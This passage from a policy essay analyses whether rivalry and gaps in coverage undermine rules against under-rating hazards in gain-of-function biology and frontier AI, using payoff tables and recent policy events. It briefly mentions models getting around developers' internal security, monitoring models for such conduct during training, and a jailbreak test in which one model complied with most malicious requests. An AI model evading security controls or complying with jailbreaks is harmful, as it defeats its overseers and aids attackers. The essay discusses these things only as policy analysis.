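Clearer rules would also be harder to read in one's own favour, and efforts to write them have begun. NIH (2026) put out a draft biosafety policy for comment in August and promises supporting materials to accompany it, including information on risk groups and containment. Gillum and Rebecca Moritz, another biosafety specialist, have been asking colleagues for suggestions on guidance for the gain-of-function policy, according to the Pandora Report (2026), a biosecurity newsletter. The best guidance would include cases like the Boston chimera, with the comparison to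 use in each and the reason for it.

Even with good guidance, someone still has to judge experiments that resemble none of the examples, and at present that person usually wants to run them.

The wrong remedy can also make matters worse. Gillum and Vogel argue that when rules are vague and the consequences severe, people stop managing the risk and concentrate on showing that they complied. A biosafety officer who fears a five-year ban may spend time documenting why an experiment is ordinary instead of asking the investigator what happens if it isn't. An agency that wants to punish concealment should therefore publish its examples first. Investigators would then have less to fear from an honest mistake, and those who ignored an example that matched their experiment would find it much harder to claim they had made one.

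## Whether rivalry and gaps in coverage cancel the incentives

A developer that understands the rules and wants to follow them can still lose customers to a rival that rates the same hazard lower. Sceptics of national incentives conclude that honest developers will lose customers until they stop being honest, or will move somewhere with weaker rules. Supporters of regulation reply that a rule that binds every rival removes this disadvantage.

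### Two companies in one market

Suppose companies A and B each have a finished AI model that belongs in the higher class. Each will earn $50 million if they release at the same time. A company that rates its model high spends $5 million on safeguards and releases two months later. If its rival rates low and releases first, the rival takes $15 million of profit from it. If both delay, customers wait and neither loses sales. Each model sold without safeguards costs each company $8 million on average, because an accident would damage trust in the whole industry.

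| Profit in $ million | B rates high | B rates low |
|---|---|---|
| A rates high | A 45, B 45 | A 22, B 57 |
| A rates low | A 57, B 22 | A 34, B 34 |

A earns $12 million more by rating low, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore rate low and earn $34 million each, although they would have earned $45 million each if both had been honest.

A sanction on both companies makes each prefer a high rating if the expected cost of rating low is more than $12 million. If that cost is $15 million, a company with an honest rival earns $42 million by rating low and $45 million by rating high. With a dishonest rival, it earns $19 million by rating low and $22 million by rating high. Both companies therefore rate high, neither pays the sanction, and each earns $11 million more than without the rule. So a company that rates dishonestly can sincerely want a law against doing so. If the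 chance of punishment is 5 percent, the total sanction would have to be $300 million for its expected cost to be $15 million.

Now suppose the regulator cannot enforce the rule against B, which rates low. A still earns $22 million by rating high and $19 million by rating low, so it stays honest. But it would earn $34 million without the rule, so it has a reason to lobby for repeal, or to move abroad if moving costs less than $12 million.

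The sanction can also fail outright if releasing second costs a developer enough, so a rule that works when it covers everyone may be too weak when it misses one close rival. If releasing after B cost A $30 million instead of $15 million, A would earn only $7 million by rating high. A would do better to rate low and risk the sanction, unless the sanction's expected cost rose above $27 million.

Whether A's honesty still protects the public depends on the hazard. A careful laboratory prevents its own accidents even if other laboratories are careless, and so does an AI company that keeps its agents inside their sandbox. Misuse is different because attackers can choose their model. If A's model refuses to help with a weapon and B's equally capable model helps, the attacker will use B's. If B is behind, A's safeguards protect the public only until B catches up. That may not take long, since open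 models are only months behind the closed frontier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some AI companies' safety frameworks allow safeguards to depend partly on what rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind says in its September 2025 framework that its adoption of some protections may depend on whether others adopt them.

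Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this pledge was part of the company's original policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

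The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It also commits Anthropic to staying in line with those recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that earlier versions already let the company revise key commitments if rivals did not adhere to similar ones.

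Anthropic had a commercial interest in dropping a promise to stop. It also acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, has not yet arisen. The change therefore reflects what Anthropic expects its rivals to do rather than what they have already done. The conditional commitments make its explanation somewhat more credible because they would bind the company if its rivals became more careful, although Anthropic decides when it is confident enough for them to apply.

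The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That could affect the grades they gave, but anyone can check the finding by comparing old and new frameworks. The finding is weaker evidence that rivalry was the cause, because only some of the companies cited competitors, and a company that drops a pledge because it is expensive would prefer to blame its rivals.

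Most of these clauses let a company relax its safeguards but not its hazard ratings. A company that can openly drop a safeguard has less reason to lie about the hazard, because a higher rating restricts it less. Rivalry might then leave the public with accurate ratings but little protection.

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August although its rivals did not have to stop, which seems to contradict the sceptics. But a Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web thought that only the leading companies could risk easing off, and doubted that xAI would ever do so voluntarily. OpenAI was also under investigation over the Hugging Face attack, so a second accident would have harmed it far more than usual.

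### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. Chen reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This monitoring would cover part of the testing period that SB 53's incident-reporting rule leaves out. OpenAI also asked for stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security.

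A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had warned in its letter to Governor Newsom that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. By August 2026 it was already paying for much of what it wanted the law to require. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary.

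A company that has already decided to be careful can gain a lot from a shared rule. In the example, A's profit rises from $22 million to $45 million when B must be honest too. OpenAI's request is therefore good evidence that a leading developer expects to benefit from binding its rivals, but not that it would accept a burden they escaped. The proposed monitoring rule also covered only the kind of attack that had just embarrassed OpenAI, and gave outsiders no say in how the company rates its models.

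OpenAI went further in September, when Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules and independent assessments in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. These requirements would apply to the handful of best-resourced laboratories and exempt start-ups, so they would not hold back a small newcomer, but they could still hurt OpenAI's closest competitors.

Employees have less to gain commercially from such rules, and many hold shares that could lose value in a slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these workers asked Washington to help build a plan for slowing AI development. Their request suggests that many people at these companies think no employer can safely slow down alone.

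### Biology without federal money

The 2026 biology policy has a large gap inside the United States because its prohibition applies only to federal funding. Its first footnote states that stopping all DGOF research by American entities would require "additional statutory action". The government plans to have a working group explore rules for privately funded work. For now, compliance is voluntary for institutions without federal life-sciences funding.

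Even a university with federal funding only has to report privately funded DGOF work, not stop it. An investigator who would lose a $3 million federal grant by rating a dangerous experiment honestly could therefore do so and still run it with a private donor's money. A university might also move the project to a separate institute with no federal funding, since the policy has no rule for when affiliated bodies count as one.

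A statute can close this gap. In 2023 Florida banned research that is reasonably likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, whoever pays for it. The federal select agent rules also apply to private laboratories, but they cover only listed agents.

### Moving out of reach

Investigators cannot keep using an American grant if they move a project to a country of concern, and an agency must assess the oversight in other countries before it funds risky work there. But an investigator with foreign funding can leave the American system.

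Stem-cell research is a useful comparison. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research to existing cell lines, while privately funded work stayed legal. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern found in 2012 that American output fell 35 to 40 percent below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003. It then recovered, largely because scientists at elite American institutions and those with foreign partners found ways around the restriction.

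Dangerous pathogen research would probably be harder to move than stem cell research. Stem cell research attracted billions of dollars from people hoping for cures, but few donors will pay to make a flu virus more transmissible. A virologist also needs a high-containment laboratory and may face strict rules at the destination. The European Union, for example, regulates modified microbes under the directive that requires stricter containment in cases of doubt.

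Evidence from industry also suggests that when rules tighten, some work moves abroad but most stays. Rema Hanna found in 2010 that American multinationals facing tighter air-pollution rules increased their foreign assets by about 5 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent.

AI companies can move staff more easily than a virologist can move a laboratory, but moving may not let them escape regulation. When OpenAI argued in 2024 that SB 1047 would drive companies out of California, Senator Scott Wiener replied, in a statement reproduced by Longterm Wiki, that the bill covered any company doing business there, wherever it was based. The EU's AI Act likewise covers foreign companies that put models on the European market. A company that would lose $100 million in profit by abandoning those customers would not do so to avoid a rating that would cost it $20 million.

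### Open weights, foreign developers and internal models

Controlling market access gives regulators much less power over open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights. Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek's chatbot blocked in January 2025, but people could still download the model from other sites. Fines are also hard to collect from a developer with no local office or assets.

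The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai or Mistral in evidence it collected up to June 2026. Mistral told Axios that customers can add the controls they need to its open models, and that outside scrutiny helps keep a few companies from deciding in private what is safe. Open weights make a developer's hazard rating easier to check, but they also let users remove safeguards. Mistral is French and subject to the AI Act, so regulators have more power over it than over the three Chinese developers.

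Lehane argued that frontier rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name". A capability-based rule could address this concern by not covering weaker open models. But if it exempted every open model, however capable, company B would be legally exempt.

Models that a company uses only internally create another gap. SB 53 requires large developers to send California regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but a weak assessment produces a reassuring summary. The FRONTIER Act would go further and, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, require large developers to report any catastrophic risk arising from internal use. The pressure to under-classify would remain, because strict safeguards can slow the research that produces a company's next model.

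### The fight over state laws

Federal pre-emption, meaning federal law that overrides state law, could close gaps between states or remove the strongest rules now in force. Congress rejected broad versions twice in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip one from the budget bill, and negotiators left another out of the annual defence bill, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025).

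The Trump administration then tried other ways to limit state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law already overrides some conflicting state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that none of these measures is a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws this way.

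Lawsuits may weaken AI regulation even without a ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. The lawsuits may not have been the reason, since Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original act.

The approach in Congress is also changing. In November, Trahan proposed a federal floor that would let states keep stronger protections, instead of barring new state rules in the areas that the FRONTIER Act covers. Democrats take control of the House in January, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill must still survive a possible presidential veto.

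Pre-emption would not necessarily weaken the incentives. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while the July version of the FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation per day. A 60-day violation could therefore cost a company $60 million. With a 25 percent chance of punishment, the expected cost would be $15 million, enough to keep both companies honest in the first example. The worst outcome would be a court striking down the state rules before Congress replaced them.

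### Remedies that can survive gaps

Penalties, presumptive thresholds and a heavier burden of proof depend most on wide coverage, because they can put covered companies at a disadvantage to rivals that aren't covered. Safe harbours depend on it much less, because they reduce the drawbacks of honest classification for the companies they cover.

Suppose the rule doesn't cover B, and A may sell its provisionally rated model to vetted customers while it finishes the safeguards. If those sales recover $10 million, A earns $32 million by rating high and $34 million, before any sanction, by rating low. An expected sanction of $5 million, which was too small before, is now enough to make A rate honestly. A also has little reason to leave, because the rule costs it only $2 million.

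Whistleblower protection also adds little to an honest company's costs, though it protects only employees the law covers. Publicly funded evaluators can sometimes test models from developers outside a regulator's territory, because they can download open-weight models without the developer's permission. In September 2025 the American institute CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. CAISI is part of a government competing with China, but evaluators elsewhere can download the same weights and repeat the test.

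### Comparing covered and uncovered developers

Researchers should measure how regulated and unregulated developers' ratings change after a rule takes effect, because a simple comparison of the two groups could reflect many other differences between them. They should also separate regulated developers that have a close unregulated rival from those that do not. Outside panels would again do the rating blind.

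| Share of hazardous work rated too low (invented results) | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Covered, with no close uncovered rival | 20% | 10% |
| Covered, with a close uncovered rival | 20% | 18% |
| Not covered | 20% | 21% |

These results would support the sceptics, because the rule hardly changed the ratings of companies with an uncovered rival. If the figure in the second row had also fallen to 10 percent, the rivalry argument would look much weaker.

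American biology offers the better chance to run this test. Federally funded institutions must have review panels in place by mid-January 2027, while institutions without federal funding need not create any. Researchers could collect proposals from both groups now and again two years later. They should also check who paid for the later projects, because ratings could appear to improve only because the riskiest work had moved to private funders. However, institutions outside the policy have no duty to share their proposals, and those that volunteer will probably be the more careful ones.
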